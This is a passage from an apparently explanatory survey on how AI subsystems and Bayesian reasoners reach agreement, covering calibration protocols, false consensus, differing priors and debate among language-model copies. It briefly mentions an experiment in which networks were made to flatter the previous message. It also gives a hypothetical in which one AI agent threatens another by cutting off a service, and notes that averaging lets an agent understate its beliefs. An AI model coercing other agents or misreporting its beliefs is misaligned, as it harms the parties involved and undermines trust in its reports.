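The paper's proof requires a long track record. For two parties who exchange probabilities, the number of cases grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion for ε = δ = 0.1. Each round may lower the average squared error by only ε²δ, or 0.001, so calibration errors have to be about that small. Achieving this takes roughly 1,000 ranges for the other party's prediction, with about a million cases in each. The constants in the proof raise the total to about 14 trillion.

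A hospital with 100 new patients a day would take more than 27,000 years to see a billion patients. An AI subsystem that handled a million cases a day would take less than three years to reach a billion cases, provided that it learned the outcome of each one.

For recommendations, the number of cases required grows as *d*³*k*⁵/(ε²δ²), where *d* is the number of quantities and *k* is the number of actions. Ignoring constant factors, with ε = δ = 0.1, one quantity and two actions require 320,000 cases, while ten quantities and three actions require 2.4 billion. When many parties exchange probabilities, the number grows as *n*⁶/(ε¹²δ⁶), where *n* is the number of parties. Ten parties would need 10²⁴ cases at the same ε and δ.

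These figures are enough for even the worst possible sequence of cases, and ordinary problems may need far smaller ones. *Collaborative Prediction* gives simpler methods for when all the cases come from one fixed distribution and the parties can train in advance.

Shi and colleagues tested training in advance with language models. Two copies of a model each saw half the cells of a six-by-six maze with a single solution. They exchanged four messages before every move, and one wrong move ended the attempt. For three of the four older OpenAI models tested, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging recommended moves. The researchers then used 100 mazes with known solutions to train a small neural network to correct each stated probability, taking the previous message into account. With this correction, the average success rate on 30 other mazes at least doubled for all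 four models.

Some of the improvement had little to do with communication. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced every prediction of "up" or "left" with even odds on "down" and "right" did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule.

Shi and colleagues ran a clearer test of conversation calibration, using small neural networks trained specifically on mazes. They made the networks' probabilities overconfident and also pulled each one towards the previous message, as a flatterer would. Success then fell from round to round. A correction based on both the current and the previous message restored nearly all of the lost performance.

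### When outcomes are rare, late or missing

The guarantee applies to the share of cases in which the parties agree, so it does not ensure agreement in any particular case. For ideal Bayesians, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* derives a guarantee for a single conversation, with a limit of 3/(ε²δ) messages. But this derivation requires a common prior, because it assumes that each day's case is drawn independently from a known prior. The first day is then no different from the rest, so what holds on most days probably holds on the first.

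Without a prior, subsystems that face a decision only once have to rely on the track record from similar decisions. Collina and colleagues point out in their tutorial that no two patients have exactly the same history, so even medical predictions depend on grouping different cases. For a decision with few precedents, the subsystems may disagree about which cases belong in the group, and calibration can't settle that disagreement.

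Late outcomes cause a different problem, because the protocol assumes that both parties learn each day's outcome before the next case. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, a subsystem could keep 30 sets of records and use one each day in rotation, so that the outcome of a set's last case has always arrived before it uses that set again. It would then need about 30 times as many cases. If conditions changed in the meantime, the predictions could be calibrated on average over the whole period but wrong for months at a time.

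When the parties exchange recommendations, the protocol requires a measure of how well each recommended action would have done. Both parties can calculate this if the outcome is something like the type of infection, which lets them work out the value of every treatment. It is much harder when subsystems disagree about whether to repair an old system or replace it, because they will see the result of only one plan. If such choices come up often, the subsystems could sometimes pick between the two recommendations at random and build up a record for both, though this means sometimes carrying out the plan they expect to be worse.

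## Reasoners who agree on a wrong or empty answer

Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the results differ. As with the earlier question about "an old woman or a young man", it is common knowledge that both give this a probability of 1/2, even though they would know the answer if they pooled their evidence. The standard protocol doesn't help, because neither can infer the other's result from hearing "1/2".

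The problem can be worse with more reasoners. If fifty subsystems each observe one fair coin flip and estimate the probability that the total number of heads is odd, forty-nine of them could pool their observations and their estimate would still be 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such ties are rare among reasoners who announce exact estimates, but bounded reasoners have to round. If Alice's coin lands heads 51% of the time, Bob says 0.51 when he has tails and 0.49 when he has heads, which reveals his coin. But in Aaronson's protocol with two-bit messages and ε = 0.1, both would say "medium" every time and learn nothing.

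### Evidence that overlaps and evidence that combines

Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) call this outcome a false consensus in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*. Whether it can happen depends on how the evidence is divided. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more.

One way to measure the worth of evidence is by how much it lowers the average squared error of an estimate. Suppose a machine is faulty half the time, and two sensors each report its condition correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors.

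| | Error with no evidence | Error with one piece | Error with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.118 |
| Two coins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

One sensor lowers the error by 0.09, and adding the other lowers it by only 0.042 more, so the sensors are substitutes. Knowing one coin doesn't lower the error on its own, but it lowers the error by 0.25 for someone who already knows the other coin.

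Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) proved in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* that agreement brings accuracy if the evidence meets a condition called rectangle substitutes. When Alice's observation is limited to one set of possibilities and Bob's to another, Alice's exact observation must be worth no more to someone who knows Bob's than to someone who doesn't. This must hold for every such pair of sets because a conversation gradually narrows down what each reasoner might have seen.

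Let ε be a quarter of the average squared gap between the two estimates when the conversation ends. Under this condition, the average squared distance between either estimate and the pooled estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3), whatever protocol the reasoners used.

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals, placed so that Alice's and Bob's estimates usually fall in the same one. Bob can therefore usually guess Alice's interval, and learning it for certain would hardly change his estimate. Within an interval, the rest of Alice's evidence barely changes her estimate, so it would help an outsider little. Under the substitutes condition, it would help Bob no more than it would help an outsider, so his estimate must already be close to the pooled one. This last step fails for the two coins, because Alice's coin tells an outsider nothing but would settle the question for Bob.

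Shorter intervals make the leftover evidence less valuable, but they also make the two estimates more likely to fall in different intervals. Balancing these two errors produces the cube root, which makes the guarantee weak. If the typical gap between the estimates is 0.01, the bound on the squared distance is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can guarantee by always saying 1/2. To guarantee a typical distance of 0.1 from the pooled estimate, the typical gap must be about 0.00006. The limit for Aaronson's protocol is then a trillion messages, although Frongillo and colleagues show that much shorter protocols exist when the condition holds.

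The condition also makes agreement more stable, because it limits any later gaps between the estimates, and this limit shrinks with ε. If the evidence violates the condition by at most δ on average, the bound on the squared distance rises by only δ. In the two-coin example δ is 1/4, which is exactly the squared distance between the agreed estimate and the pooled one.

Kong and Schoenebeck have a simpler bound for evidence that is independent once we know the outcome, like the two sensors' reports. They measure evidence by how many bits of uncertainty about the outcome it removes. If, after a conversation, no reasoner's private evidence would add more than ε bits, then the evidence of all *n* reasoners together would add at most *n*ε. The proof adds the reasoners' evidence one piece at a time. Each piece adds at most what it would add alone, whatever the reasoners have said. With ε = 0.01,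 two reasoners have missed at most 0.02 bits. Fifty could have missed up to half a bit, which is half the uncertainty in an even yes-or-no question. The bound fails for the two coins, since each alone adds 0 bits and together they add 1.

Complements also make it harder to reward subsystems for what they contribute. Suppose Alice speaks, then Bob, then Alice again, and each is rewarded for how much their evidence reduces uncertainty at that point. If Alice reveals her coin at the start, she earns nothing, and Bob then earns the full bit. If she waits until Bob has revealed his, she earns the full bit instead. Kong and Schoenebeck give a new proof of an earlier result that under such a scheme it is stable for both to reveal substitutes as early as possible and complements as late as possible.

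### When neither side can improve alone

A designer will rarely know enough about the evidence to check either condition. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues require only that the parties match the best model in some chosen class that uses both parties' data, even if they don't reach the pooled estimate.

Their weak-learning condition must hold for every possible distribution of cases. Whenever a model in this joint class beats the best constant prediction, some model that uses only Alice's data or only Bob's must also beat that constant prediction, though perhaps by much less.

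In machine learning, boosting means building an accurate predictor from ones that are only slightly better than guessing. The boosting theorem in *Collaborative Prediction* concerns a set of predictions that neither party can improve with its own models, even within a group of cases that received the same prediction. If a joint model could do better on all the cases with a prediction of 70%, for example, then by the weak-learning condition Alice or Bob could also do better alone. Since neither can, the predictions are at least as accurate as the best joint model.

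To reach such predictions, the parties follow a stricter version of conversation calibration and talk for a fixed number of rounds, even if they agree earlier. Given enough cases and rounds, they reach a round in which neither can improve the predictions much, and later rounds do not make the predictions noticeably worse.

The condition holds when each joint model is the sum of a function of Alice's data and a function of Bob's, as linear models are, and these functions are bounded. If the sum helps predict the outcome, at least one part must be correlated with the outcome, so a scaled-down version of that part predicts better than a constant. For functions between −1 and 1, a joint improvement of 0.1 in squared error guarantees an improvement of only 0.1²/16, or about 0.0006, for one party alone. The final guarantee is therefore loose. If the parties could still lower the average squared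 error by 0.0001 on their own, the best joint model might lower it by as much as 0.08.

The guarantee covers some cases where two reasoners' data are of little use separately but very useful together. Suppose Alice's thermometer reading is the temperature plus electrical interference, and Bob measures only the interference. If the interference has 99 times the variance of the temperature, Alice's best linear estimate lowers the squared error by just 1%, and Bob's data is useless alone. But when Bob hears Alice's estimate, he can work out her reading, subtract the interference and get the exact temperature. The guarantee weakens as the interference grows, because the joint model must subtract ever larger numbers that nearly cancel.

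The theorem holds for the two coins but gives no useful guarantee, because no sum of a function of Alice's coin and a function of Bob's predicts better than a constant 1/2, so the parties already match the best model in the class. Collina and colleagues extend the result to ideal Bayesians with any common prior, whose estimates after a long enough conversation are at least as accurate as the best bounded linear function of their combined data. They also prove that for any classes that fail the weak-learning condition, there are cases where neither party can improve the predictions but a joint model could.

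When each party speaks only once, the order matters. If Bob goes first in the thermometer example, his best estimate is the average temperature, and Alice never receives the interference data. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) studies networks where each agent sees one variable, fits a linear model to it and to the predictions it receives, and passes on only its own prediction. In a chain, where each agent receives one prediction, no finite length guarantees the best linear prediction when there are at least three variables, even if the designer knows the distribution of the data and can choose the order. For suitably scaled data, the best chain of 100 agents can still have up to about 0.01 of excess squared error.

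If each agent receives two predictions, one fixed network reaches the best linear prediction for every distribution. The number of agents it needs is proportional to the square of the number of variables, with a very large constant. So a designer who wants subsystems to pass on only their conclusions should let each one receive conclusions from at least two others.

### Agreeing on an action

Subsystems might agree on what to do without agreeing on anything useful. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, from August 2026, adapts the standard protocol to reasoners who share a goal and must choose an action. In each round, each of the two reasoners announces the action it expects to score best, and a public rule breaks ties.

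Such agreement can be temporary, so the paper also defines lasting agreement. Reasoners reach it when each one's best action is the same for every observation it could have made, given the conversation so far, so further announcements would reveal nothing.

Reasoners can agree permanently on an answer that is almost always wrong. In a two-person version of the paper's example, Alice and Bob each receive a random whole number from 0 to 1,023 and have to name the remainder when the sum is divided by 1,024. A correct answer scores 0.99, or 1 if the remainder is 0. Whatever her number, Alice considers every remainder equally likely, so the slightly higher score for 0 makes it her best guess. The same is true for Bob. They agree on 0 immediately and never change their answer, but it is right only once in 1,024 times. If they had told each other their numbers, which takes ten bits each, they would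 have scored at least 0.99.

Doubling the range of the numbers adds only two bits to what the reasoners must communicate, but it halves the value of their agreement. The value therefore falls exponentially with the problem's communication complexity *c*, the smallest number of bits needed to achieve the target score.

The paper proves that it can't fall any faster. If scores are never negative, two reasoners in lasting agreement achieve at least the target score divided by 2^(*c*/2). Some limit must exist because a conversation of *c* bits can end in at most 2^*c* ways, each leading to one action, so at least one ending contributes 1/2^*c* or more of the total score. The agreed action does at least as well as the action chosen at that ending, because otherwise someone would prefer that action. A more careful count of how the endings divide Alice's and Bob's observations gives the stronger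 bound of 1/2^(*c*/2). This bound weakens as the evidence is spread over more reasoners. For *c* = 10, the guaranteed share of the target is 1/32 for two reasoners and about 1/890 for fifty.

Lasting agreement can also take far too long. Suppose Alice and Bob each receive a number from 1 to 1,000, and have to say whether their numbers are equal. They know that the numbers are either equal or next to each other, and that each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each unequal one. Someone with a number from 2 to 999 could be in one equal pair or two unequal ones, and so gives "equal" a probability of 43%. Someone with 1 or 1,000 could be in only one unequal pair, and so gives it 60%.

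If both hold 500, both say "not equal". This rules out 1 and 1,000, so the range now runs from 2 to 999, and both say "not equal" again in the next round. They agree on the wrong answer for 499 rounds before both switch to "equal". Announcing probabilities would be no faster, since every number between the ends of the range gives the same 43%. If each instead used one bit to say whether their number is odd or even, they would know at once whether the numbers match.

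In the paper's alternative protocol, each reasoner reports only the class of its observation, and the reasoners stop whether or not they agree. The algorithm chooses the classes so that replacing exact scores with class averages makes little difference for any action, any set of Alice's observations and any set of Bob's. A short conversation only sorts cases into such sets, so the reasoners would do nearly as well in it if they knew just the classes. Because the class averages are true averages, the score the reasoners expect from reporting their classes is the score they get on average.

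This protocol works whenever a short, good conversation exists, which is a weaker requirement than rectangle substitutes or weak learning. But its guaranteed limit on communication is high. With two actions, *c* = 2 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the limit is on the order of 800 bits, ignoring constant factors. Sending the whole observation would take fewer bits unless there were more than 2⁸⁰⁰ possible observations, and the algorithm could never process that many.

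### What agreement tells a designer

If the agreed probabilities are calibrated, a designer can infer more from agreement near 0 or 1 than from agreement near 50%. In cases where the subsystems agree on *p*, the estimates they would reach by pooling their evidence average *p*. Since those estimates lie between 0 and 1, their average squared distance from *p* is at most *p*(1 − *p*). At 50% this limit is 0.25, so pooling could move every estimate to 0 or 1. At 99% it is about 0.01, and the pooled estimate can be below one half in at most 2% of cases. This reasoning fails without calibration, for example when language models converge on a confident wrong answer.

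Agreement on an action is even less informative, because the best available action may still be a bad one. Designers should therefore have subsystems report an expected score with each recommendation. In the remainder problem, Alice and Bob would both have reported expected scores of about 0.001.

A designer can't tell from a low expected score or a probability near 50% whether the subsystems hold complementary evidence or know very little. One way to find out is to give one subsystem both sets of data in a random sample of cases and check whether it does better. With fifty subsystems there are 1,225 pairs to test, and testing pairs would miss a problem like the fifty coins, where the evidence doesn't help until one subsystem has all of it.

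## Reasoners who start from different priors

Pooling evidence settles a disagreement only if both sides would draw the same conclusion from it. Suppose Alice and Bob have no private evidence, but she gives a plan a 70% chance of success and he gives it 50%. Neither learns anything from hearing the other's number, so they will still disagree however long they talk, and their disagreement is common knowledge.

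When Alice and Bob have different priors, Aumann's averaging still works for each of them separately. Each one's posterior equals their own prior probability of the event given S, the set of states that the zigzag reaches. In Aumann's theorem, the two posteriors are equal only because Alice and Bob have the same prior *p*. Cowen and Hanson review many ways to relax Aumann's assumptions and conclude that only relaxing the common prior makes a big difference.

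A common prior also removes many everyday excuses for disagreement because, as Aaronson points out, it would include a shared probability for every way of reading an ambiguous sentence or weighing a piece of evidence.

Reasoners with different priors can still learn from each other. If Bob knows Alice's prior, he can work out what evidence would have led her to her estimate and then apply his own prior to that evidence. But he also knows what she would conclude from his information, so once they know each other's estimates, neither can attribute their remaining disagreement to private information.

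### The case for a common prior

Harsanyi held that only differences in information should lead to differences in belief. Cowen and Hanson support this view with the example of two jurors in the same trial. They argue that it would be disturbing if the jurors' honest beliefs about the crime depended on personal traits unrelated to it.

They also argue that anyone who thinks some beliefs are irrational must accept some limits on priors. Evidence rarely settles a question completely, so a person who could choose any prior could justify almost any belief. One commonly accepted limit is that the parts of a single mind should share priors. We expect these parts to give conflicting answers sometimes because they can share only a little information, but we are less willing to excuse conflicts that come from different priors. Much the same applies to the subsystems of one AI system.

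People also expect a person to keep the same prior over time and to change beliefs only in response to evidence. If the reason is that the earlier self caused the later one, then parents and children should also share a prior, and so should all humans, through their common ancestors. Most people don't go that far, and allow priors to differ from conception onward. Cowen and Hanson reply that DNA is too small to hold detailed opinions on everything people argue about, and could at best hold something general, such as a belief that one reasons better than others.

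Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, makes a formal argument out of the question of where priors come from. He imagines that each reasoner also has a pre-prior, which covers both the state of the world and who ends up with which prior. Hanson's condition, pre-rationality, is that a reasoner's prior must equal its pre-prior updated on the fact that everyone received the priors they did:

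*q*(E given everyone's priors) = *p*(E),

where *q* is the pre-prior and *p* is the reasoner's own prior.

His example is two astronomers, Alice and Bob, who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose Alice's prior probability that it is infinite is 70% and Bob's is 30%, and Alice believes that a coin toss decided who got which prior. The toss had nothing to do with the size of the universe, so her pre-prior must give an infinite universe the same probability whichever way the coin landed. But pre-rationality requires that probability to be 70% if she got her actual prior and 30% if she got Bob's.

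To keep her 70%, Alice has to believe that the process favoured her. She might think, for example, that she had a 70% chance of getting the "infinite" prior if the universe is infinite, but only a 30% chance if it is finite. Bob has to believe that the process favoured him instead.

Siblings, by contrast, inherit their parents' genes at random, and the result doesn't depend on the size of the universe. Hanson concludes that reasoners who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior, even if their pre-priors differ. The argument would apply to two AI subsystems whose priors differ only because their training started from different random numbers, because neither has any reason to think that its own random numbers reflect more information.

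### The case against

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of decisions, both come from each person's own choices. If a prior only describes how someone chooses, calling it irrational makes no more sense than calling a taste irrational.

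Cowen and Hanson mention the possible reply that choices depend on probabilities multiplied by utilities. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and values staying dry at 10 has as much reason to carry an umbrella as someone who gives rain a 30% chance and values staying dry at 20. We could therefore describe everyone as having the same prior and attribute differences in their choices to utilities. This description doesn't work for subsystems with a fixed common goal, because the goal determines their utilities. If two such subsystems have the same information, calculate perfectly and still clearly prefer different plans, their priors must differ.

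Another objection, from Hellman's *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* (2007), is that there was never a time when everyone had the same information, since people receive different sensory data from birth. Supporters of the common prior can answer that a prior can describe what a person would believe if they knew much less, even if no one ever held that belief.

Aaronson concluded from his results that the common prior was the assumption to give up. He argues that five-year-olds who go to Sunday school partly get their priors from their teachers, rather than updating a shared prior over religions.

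He doubts that a person's beliefs must follow from the prior they had at two months old, when they were arguably someone else. He also asks what would determine the common prior. Human genes can't, because a complete prior must cover the possibility of being an extraterrestrial, who would have an equal claim to share it. Mathematics might determine it instead. One proposal gives a sequence of experiences a probability proportional to 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. But that length depends on the programming language, and the choice of language is arbitrary.

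Aaronson replies to Hanson that Alice can calculate what she would believe with Bob's prior without adopting it. He claims only that more than one prior may be rational, not that every prior is. Their main disagreement is over Hanson's condition, which requires a rational reasoner to be able to defend its prior from a standpoint where it doesn't yet know which prior it will get. Aaronson sees no reason to accept this condition.

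His objections are weaker for AI subsystems with a single designer. The designer could write down one distribution and give it to all of them, so it would be clear when they shared a prior and what determined it. Whether copies of a trained language model share a prior in this sense is a separate question.

### Measuring how far apart priors are

Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* shows that reasoners whose priors are nearly the same can disagree only slightly. This refutes a common defence of the assumption of shared priors, which is that almost anything could happen without it.

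The reasoners' starting priors may not be the ones that matter. Hellman's example has eight states. Alice's prior gives states 1 to 6 a probability of 1/9 each and states 7 and 8 a probability of 1/6 each. Bob's gives states 1 to 4 a probability of 1/16 each and states 5 to 8 a probability of 3/16 each. At first, Alice gives the event {5, 6, 7, 8} a probability of about 56%, and Bob gives it 75%.

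Alice then learns which of {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8} contains the true state, and Bob learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. Whichever set each of them learns, they treat the states in it as equally likely. These are the posteriors they would have if both had started by giving every state a probability of 1/8, so Aumann's theorem now applies to them.

Hellman therefore considers every prior that could have produced Alice's current posteriors and every prior that could have produced Bob's, and finds the closest pair. The prior distance between Alice and Bob is half the sum of the absolute differences between these two priors over all the states. It is zero exactly when a single prior could have produced both sets of posteriors.

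If Alice's and Bob's posteriors for an event are common knowledge, they can differ by at most the prior distance, measured over the states in S. Alice's posterior is the same throughout S, so every prior that could have produced her posteriors gives the event that same probability. The same is true for Bob, and two probability distributions can't differ on any event by more than half the sum of their absolute differences over the states.

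The bound is exact for the plan that Alice gives a 70% chance of success and Bob gives 50%. They differ by 0.2 on both success and failure, so the prior distance is 0.2.

The same bound holds for a plan's expected score on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two subsystems have a prior distance of 0.02 and common knowledge of each other's expected scores for two plans. If one subsystem prefers the first plan by more than 0.04, the other must prefer it too. Small differences between priors can therefore change the choice only when the plans have nearly equal expected scores.

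Hellman also proves that new evidence cannot increase the prior distance. As cells split, more priors become compatible with each reasoner's posteriors, so the closest pair can't move further apart. With enough splits, the distance must fall to zero. But these splits require new evidence, and Alice and Bob have none to exchange about their plan.

### Unlimited shared data

Shared evidence usually brings reasoners with different priors closer to agreement. Suppose Alice gives a machine an 80% chance of being faulty and Bob gives it 20%, and both see reports from sensors that are right 80% of the time. Each report of a fault multiplies their odds of a fault by 4. After five such reports, Alice's odds are 4,096 to 1 and Bob's are 256 to 1, so the gap between their probabilities has shrunk from 60 percentage points to less than 0.4.

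Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that if two reasoners agree about which events have zero probability, their predictions of future observations converge as they see more shared data. Results like this support the usual defence of the common prior, that people with enough shared experience will end up with nearly the same beliefs even if they started with different ones.

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this defence is weak when reasoners are even slightly unsure how the data relate to the question. Two reasoners can come to agree about all future observations and still disagree about what those observations mean.

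In a simplified example, Alice and Bob both give the machine a 50% chance of being faulty and watch the same sensor. If the machine is faulty, Alice expects the sensor to signal a fault in 70% of readings in the long run, and Bob expects 71%. Each gives the other's figure a probability of 0.01%. If the machine is sound, both expect a rate of 30%, but allow a 1% chance that a sensor defect raises it to 70%. The table shows their beliefs if 70% of the readings signal a fault.

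| Readings so far | Alice's probability of a faulty machine | Bob's probability of a faulty machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% |
| 19,000 | 99% | 51% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 1% |

The first thousand readings rule out a rate of 30%, but can't distinguish 70% from 71%. Once Bob is sure that the rate is 70%, two explanations remain. A faulty machine had a 0.01% chance of producing this rate, and a sound machine with a defective sensor had a 1% chance, so he considers the defect a hundred times as likely. More readings won't change this, because both reasoners already expect 70% of future readings to signal a fault, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies they should.

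Smaller doubts can increase the disagreement. If the chance of a defect falls to 0.1% and the chance of the other's figure falls to 0.0001%, Alice ends up at 99.9% and Bob at 0.1%.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that something similar can happen near every model in which reasoners know exactly how signals depend on the truth. Arbitrarily small doubts about this dependence can make both reasoners almost certain that their beliefs will end up substantially different, even if both expect the same rates. Each reasoner is also almost certain that it will learn the truth, but not that the other will.

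Acemoglu and colleagues find that whether small doubts have this effect depends on how quickly a reasoner's probabilities fall as a rate gets further from the expected one. Suppose Bob expects 60% from a faulty machine and 30% from a sound one, and the true rate is 70%, which is four times as far from 30% as from 60%. If his probabilities are inversely proportional to the square of the distance, his odds settle at 16 to 1 in favour of a fault, or 94%, however small his doubts are. If they follow a normal distribution, which falls much faster, he gets closer to certainty as his doubts shrink.

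The table also illustrates another of their results, which is that beliefs can stay close for a long time before they separate. A designer who tested these two subsystems after 1,000 readings would conclude that their different assumptions no longer mattered. Opening some machines to see which were faulty would be more informative, but Acemoglu and colleagues study questions that the reasoners never get to check this way.

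### Many agents and many tasks

Nayebi asks how long it takes *N* agents, some human and some AI, to agree on *M* tasks without a common prior. Each task has up to *D* possible states and a quantity between 0 and 1 that the agents want to estimate. They succeed if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every two agents' estimates are within ε of each other on every task.

The later version of this work, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, describes the following protocol for each task:

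1. The agents send one another their current estimates and rule out states that don't fit what they hear.
2. They check whether a single prior could have produced everyone's current posteriors.
3. If not, they return to step 1. If so, they all adopt that prior, which doesn't change their current posteriors.
4. They then follow Aaronson's protocol for reasoners with a common prior.

The paper's upper limit on the number of messages is proportional to *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²). For two agents and one task, Nayebi simplifies this to *D* + 1/(ε²δ²). The first term comes from the messages needed to find a common prior, and it doubles with each additional bit needed to describe the task. The second term is 10,000 when ε = δ = 0.1. The table ignores constant factors.

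| Bits needed to describe the task | Number of states, *D* | Time at 1,000 messages per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 18 minutes |
| 40 | 1,099,511,627,776 | 35 years |

The proof has a gap because it assumes that as long as the agents disagree, one of them will soon receive a message that rules out a state. This is true of reasoners with a common prior, but it can fail for others. Suppose Alice gives a plan a 70% chance of success, Bob gives it 50%, and neither has private evidence. They could repeat steps 1 to 3 forever without finding a common prior, even though there are only two states, success and failure. The limit therefore also requires that the agents have enough evidence between them and that their messages reveal it.

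If their combined evidence identifies the state, they can also agree much faster. It takes only 40 bits to specify one of 2⁴⁰ states, so Alice and Bob could send each other everything they know. Both would then know the true state, so their priors would no longer matter.

The paper also proves that, for some tasks and priors, every protocol requires a number of bits at least proportional to *MN*² log(1/ε). With 100 tasks (*M*), 50 agents (*N*) and ε = 0.001, this is about 2.5 million bits, ignoring constant factors. That is roughly 300 kilobytes, which is very little for a computer. The paper's conclusion that encoding all human values is intractable therefore follows only if those values amount to an enormous number of separate tasks.

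A stronger lower limit does grow with *D*. It is proportional to *MN*²(*D*ν + log(1/ε)), where ν is twice Hellman's prior distance for two agents. But it covers only protocols that meet two conditions. The agents must first construct a common prior in a particular way, and each bit of a message must change the relative likelihood of any two states by no more than a fixed factor. A statement of fact, such as "the valve is open", breaks the second condition, because an honest agent would send it in some states and never in others. The limit therefore doesn't apply to agents who just tell each other their evidence.

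For bounded agents, the paper extends Aaronson's trees of samples, and the time required becomes exponential in *D*. For two agents, a 20-bit task and ε = 0.1, the bound has more than ten million digits. Even if two agents share a prior and need only ε = δ = 1/2, the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits under the paper's formula and about 11,000 under Aaronson's. Much of the difference arises because the paper's formula is general and allows for many agents in an inefficient network.

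The paper proves that methods based on such trees can't always avoid the exponential amount of work. Suppose two priors differ only over a state so rare that an agent would need an exponential number of samples to see it once. Hellman's bound implies that such a small difference hardly affects the agents' estimates at first. The difference matters if later evidence suggests the rare state has occurred, and many disasters are rare states. The paper therefore recommends concentrating safety tests on the most dangerous states instead of covering all states evenly.

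### Agents built separately

Agents can also fail because each wrongly assumes that the other shares its prior. Suppose two companies build AI agents separately but agree on a welfare function, a single measure of how good an outcome is for both companies. That agreement doesn't settle what each agent should believe about the other's private information. Game theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming a common prior, but agents with different developers won't have one by default.

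For example, one agent may threaten to cut off a service that the other needs. Giving in would lower the target's payoff by 4 and losing the service would lower it by 10, so the target should give in if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the threat is binding. The threatener assumes that both agents put this chance at 60%, so it commits itself to the threat and expects the target to give in. The target actually puts the chance at 20% and refuses. The threatener then has to carry out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. Either shared prior would have prevented this, because the target would have given in at 60% and the threatener would not have made the threat at 20%.

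Subsystems with exactly the same goal have no reason to threaten each other, but they can make a similar mistake. Suppose two subsystems must choose between repairing a system and replacing it, and can't communicate. If both choose the better plan they score 1, if both choose the worse plan they score 0.5, and if they choose differently they score 0. One gives repair a 60% chance of being better, and the other gives it 40%. If each assumes that the other shares its prior, one starts a repair and the other a replacement, and they score 0. The first subsystem expects 0.8 from a joint repair and 0.7 from a joint replacement, so it would have done much better by choosing replacement too.

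The developers could prevent both failures by agreeing in advance on a rule that turns shared data into a prior, at least for the most important decisions. One such rule would select the probabilities that best fit the data both agents have seen. Averaging the probabilities that the agents report would be simpler, but the target of a threat would then gain by understating how credible it found the threat. Subsystems with a common goal have no such reason to lie, so averaging could work for them.

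## Language models that debate the same question

A designer who wants subsystems with a common prior could run many copies of one trained language model. All the copies use the same weights, so they seem closer to Aumann's reasoners than any two people are. Researchers often test such copies in multi-agent debate, where several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. If all of them receive the same question and the same facts, they have no private evidence to pool, so differences in evidence can't explain any disagreement.

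### What a trained model's prior is

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each possible output for a given input. Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that anything like a prior lies in these weights, not in the training data. Two models trained on the same text can still end up with different weights because they started from different random numbers or because their developers used different designs and fine-tuning. Two distinct models are therefore like reasoners who start from different priors, even if their training data overlaps.

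People may call two models "the same" because they share weights, pretraining or context, but only identical weights come close to Aumann's assumption of a common prior. Copies with identical weights have the same chance of producing each output when they receive the same input. Models that share only their pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text, have different weights after fine-tuning, although they may still make many of the same mistakes. Models that share a context have received the same instructions, question and messages, but may be otherwise unrelated. Context is more like evidence than a prior, so two copies with identical weights can disagree if only one has been given a certain report.

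Even if two language models have identical weights, those weights may not define a prior. In Aumann's framework, an event has one prior probability no matter how someone describes it, but Konigsberg points out that a language model can give contradictory answers when someone rewords the question.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, try to infer something like a prior from the way a model's estimates move during a discussion. Three copies of a model form a ring, and each gives probabilities for the diseases that might explain a list of symptoms. In each of five further rounds, every copy sees its own last answer and one neighbour's. The researchers ran ten cases three times each with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. They assume that a copy's next estimate is

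*x* + α(*y* − *x*) + β(*b* − *x*),

where *x* is its present estimate, *y* is its neighbour's, and *b* is a hidden "anchor" that keeps pulling the estimate towards itself. The strengths of the two pulls are α and β. For Llama, β averaged 0.34. If a copy and its neighbour both give a disease 60% and the anchor is at 95%, the copy's next estimate is 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.35, or about 72%.

Without the anchor, estimates could never leave their starting range. In 77% of the Llama runs, at least one copy's probability for the correct disease rose more than 10 percentage points above the highest starting estimate. This happened in about a quarter of the runs with the other two models. Two ideal Bayesians can also move past both of their starting estimates, but they do so by combining different evidence, and these copies had no different evidence to combine.

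The anchor describes only one of the three models, Llama, well. When Pokharel and Dantu estimated it from two runs of a case and used it to predict the third, it explained 44% of the variation in Llama's changes, compared with about 5% for simpler rules. It did not improve the predictions for Qwen on average, and it made those for gpt-oss much worse. If Llama's anchor is a kind of prior, then the first probability that a model states can be a poor guide to its prior. That prior is not particularly accurate either, since Llama's copies settled on the correct disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other models' copies.

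### Whether outputs can serve as beliefs

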